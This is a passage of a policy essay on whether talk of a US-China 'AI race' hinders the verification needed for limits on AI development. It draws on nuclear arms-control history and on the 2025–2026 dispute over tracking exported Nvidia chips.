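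Race framing could make otherwise adequate verification technology inadequate. Leaders who expect the winner to take everything will treat a smaller lead as significant, and those who think their rival will do anything to win will assume from the start that cheating is more likely. Leaders can also come to demand less verification. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Paula DeSutter, the State Department official responsible for verification, said in 2007 that many provisions of the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons were "no longer necessary", including its detailed lists and verification measures. Washington wanted less verification even though the technology had not become worse since 1991. It is hard to tell how much of this change came from friendlier relations and how much from a weaker Russia.

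More inspections will not necessarily make suspicious officials trust their rival. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers, one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount, but most supervisors trusted the unwatched worker more, since the other might have worked only because someone was watching.

### When is verification a pretext?

Governments have sometimes asked for inspections because they expected the other side to refuse. In the arms talks that began in 1969, the United States did not want to give up MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, later wrote that President Nixon had told the American delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviet side proposed a ban. The Reagan administration later refused to ban anti-satellite weapons. According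 to an analysis cited by SIPRI, officials would argue in public that nobody could verify a ban, although many of them opposed any ban.

In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) make a similar charge about nuclear testing. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and they observed the limits without ratifying the treaties. The Reagan administration rejected both treaties over verification. Van Der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainties in American monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw, and that several administrations mainly wanted to avoid asking whether the United States should stop developing new warheads that required testing.

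This charge fits the events of 1965, when better detection did not produce a complete ban. But the complaints about the 150-kiloton treaty limits cannot have been only an excuse, because officials accepted a solution once negotiators found one. The Reagan administration began negotiating new verification terms in 1987, and its successor completed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. SIPRI also accepts that most arms control proposals raise genuine verification problems, even when governments exploit them.

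Nobody has made such an offer on AI, so we lack the best test for a pretext. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers two readings of this, that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind or that perhaps nothing would. His statement is about what China is willing to do and does not mention monitoring. He is not publicly known to have asked Beijing whether it would accept a pause that both sides could check.

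A Chinese demand from about the same time is equally ambiguous. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked why the United States did not investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks. An audit is a form of verification, so this could have been an opening offer, or a condition that the author expected Washington to reject. American negotiators could have found out which by offering audits in both countries.

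### The dispute over monitored chips

American politicians have shown strong interest in one kind of AI verification, locating chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require ways of tracking advanced chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips themselves as possible methods.

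On 31 July 2025, before Congress had passed anything, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator referred to the American calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied the next day that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control, according to Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*.

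All three accounts can explain part of this dispute. The structural explanation is that no government would want a rival's hardware reporting from inside its data centres, especially if it could not be sure what else the hardware did. The two countries have similar fears about other products. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in the model. Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

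But the way American politicians promoted chip tracking, though it may be sensible for winning votes in Congress, probably made China more suspicious of a technology that a future treaty might need. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to compute power", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that location checks would help American AI stay "dominant globally".

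Gallagher (2011), in *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero*, describes this problem in nuclear diplomacy, warning that advocates can defeat their own aims if they win support at home with measures that predictably increase opposition abroad. For example, American officials could reassure voters about nuclear cuts by promising stronger conventional weapons and missile defences, but those promises would make the cuts look more dangerous to Russia and China. Chip tracking has a similar difficulty, because the argument that persuades Congress gives China a reason to refuse.

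There are also signs of pretext on both sides. According to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Washington allowed H20 sales to resume so that China would stay "addicted" to American technology. This gave Beijing a commercial reason to discourage companies from buying the chips, whatever it thought of their security.

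The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that opposed the bill, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' requests to confirm his account. If Foster is right, the association exaggerated a technical difficulty, much as opponents of a test ban had done.

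The bill then advanced without any change in China's position. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither had yet become law. Nvidia had also announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its processors for American government audits.

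The dispute is weak evidence of whether China would accept chip monitoring as part of a treaty, because the American proposals were one-sided. They would let the United States track chips abroad but give China no information about chips in America. A fairer test would be an offer to monitor both countries' chips with devices that engineers from each side had examined. If Beijing still refused because of the risk of espionage, that would be good evidence that verification is a barrier independent of the race framing.

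### Who asked for verification research?

If talk of a race discouraged governments from funding verification research, it would be partly responsible for the lack of tools. More than six years after researchers started the field in 2020, Amodo wrote that tool developers still needed guidance from governments and companies on which claims mattered most. At least one government funds some of the work, by paying for the team trying to defeat Lucid Computing's verification methods.

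Public figures on total spending are scarce, but the field must be small. If it employs 50 people and each costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, the total comes to $25 million. Nvidia made almost 100 times as much in one recent quarter from selling its less advanced chips in China. The cost per person is a guess, but even a total several times higher would be tiny compared with the industry a treaty would have to monitor.

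Governments took much more initiative on nuclear testing. From 1959, while diplomats were still negotiating a ban, an American defence research agency ran Project Vela to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though two decades would be far too slow for AI.

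The aggravated-barrier account plausibly explains the lack of investment in AI verification. A government that intends to win a race has little reason to develop ways of proving that it has slowed down. Congress's choices fit this explanation, since the tool it wanted most would help the United States stay ahead. Race framing may even have sped up the development of that tool, which a treaty could use to keep a register of chips.

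However, other explanations fit as well. Few officials were worried about losing control of AI when verification research began, so they had no obvious reason to fund it. No verification technology was mature by August 2026, so even governments with no hope of winning the race had not produced one. Showing that race rhetoric held back verification research would require evidence from budget records, such as a research proposal that officials rejected because it might help people who wanted to slow AI down.

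The field may also be stuck because each group is waiting for another. Developers want governments to say what a treaty would need to check, while governments may not consider a treaty until they see working tools. The Center for American Progress says important groups may ignore the idea of slowing AI until one or both governments call it a priority.

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar argument in the 1950s. The Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, complained that discussing controls before agreeing on disarmament was like arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. As SIPRI reconstructs it, the Americans answered that there was no point in shooting the bear if nobody knew how to preserve the skin. Joint research is a sensible way out of this argument because it costs little and does not oblige either country to accept a limit.

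### What would remain if leaders changed their language?

Even if American and Chinese leaders stopped talking about a race, inspecting a data centre could still expose trade secrets and military work. Xiao calls the main obstacles to cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI "less technical than political", and asks both sides to moderate their talk of rivalry. But verifying a limit on what the two governments themselves may build would require much more access than such cooperation would.

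Friendlier language also would not remove the fear of a decisive lead. Daley points out that if a large enough lead in AI gave a country a lasting advantage, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring, because monitoring would warn its rival. The country behind might welcome it. Their disagreement would come from their positions in the contest, so it could arise even between governments that were polite to each other.

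In 1946, only a year after they had been allies, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether verification should come before disarmament. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy in stages, and said it would give up its own control only as that system came into operation. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and working out how to check compliance afterwards. SIPRI considers both governments sincere and attributes the difference to their histories. But each proposal also suited the country that made it, since the American plan would have preserved the American monopoly for a time and the Soviet plan would have ended it.

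Harsh rhetoric can also be a response to real danger. Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored clear evidence of the coming German invasion. The Soviet Union later cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials who spoke of Soviet deceit were sometimes right, and more trusting language would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme.

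Even so, leaders' beliefs do not always follow their rival's behaviour. SIPRI cites a study of the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, which found no correlation between Soviet actions and his attitude towards the Soviet Union. If some Soviet leaders had wanted better relations after Stalin's death, they might have had no way of convincing him. A treaty with a verification system would have had the same problem, because Dulles could have read evidence of compliance as another trick.

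Daley describes how the structural and political problems can worsen each other. A government restricts inspectors because it fears espionage, so its rival can't be sure it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more proof. Inspectors then ask for more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better technology may not help, since an AI system that is good at detecting a forbidden training run may also be good at inferring military secrets from harmless-looking records. This cycle could begin without any talk of a race, but such talk would strengthen the opponents who demand more proof.

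Daley's remedies deal with both parts of the cycle. Engineers would design monitoring systems so that each country could check exactly what information left its own data centres. A panel that both governments trusted would test claims about possible cheating, so that opponents could not invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close. Neither measure would work if the governments did not trust the panel.

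### Necessary for a limit, or for all cooperation?

The two governments cooperated on AI without verification in the nuclear statement of 2024 and the incident channel of 2026, though a limit on AI development may still have needed verification.

The claim about development limits is much more plausible, but it may not apply to all of them. The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years without inspections, so a short pause on AI might not need much verification either. Satellites could monitor compliance with a limit on very large new data centres. For a lasting cap on training, both governments would probably have needed good evidence of compliance, though how good that evidence had to be would have depended on the standard they chose.

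If verification was necessary for such a cap, the lack of it was enough to prevent one. But that might not be why no cap exists, since perhaps neither government wanted one. Anyone who argues that verification was the actual obstacle needs evidence that at least one government wanted a cap and gave up because it could not check the other's compliance.

Without race framing, officials might have found it easier to propose a cap, fund verification research or accept weaker proof of compliance. But critics of that framing would still need to show that the two governments could then have agreed on inspections and on which country would be ahead when the cap took effect.
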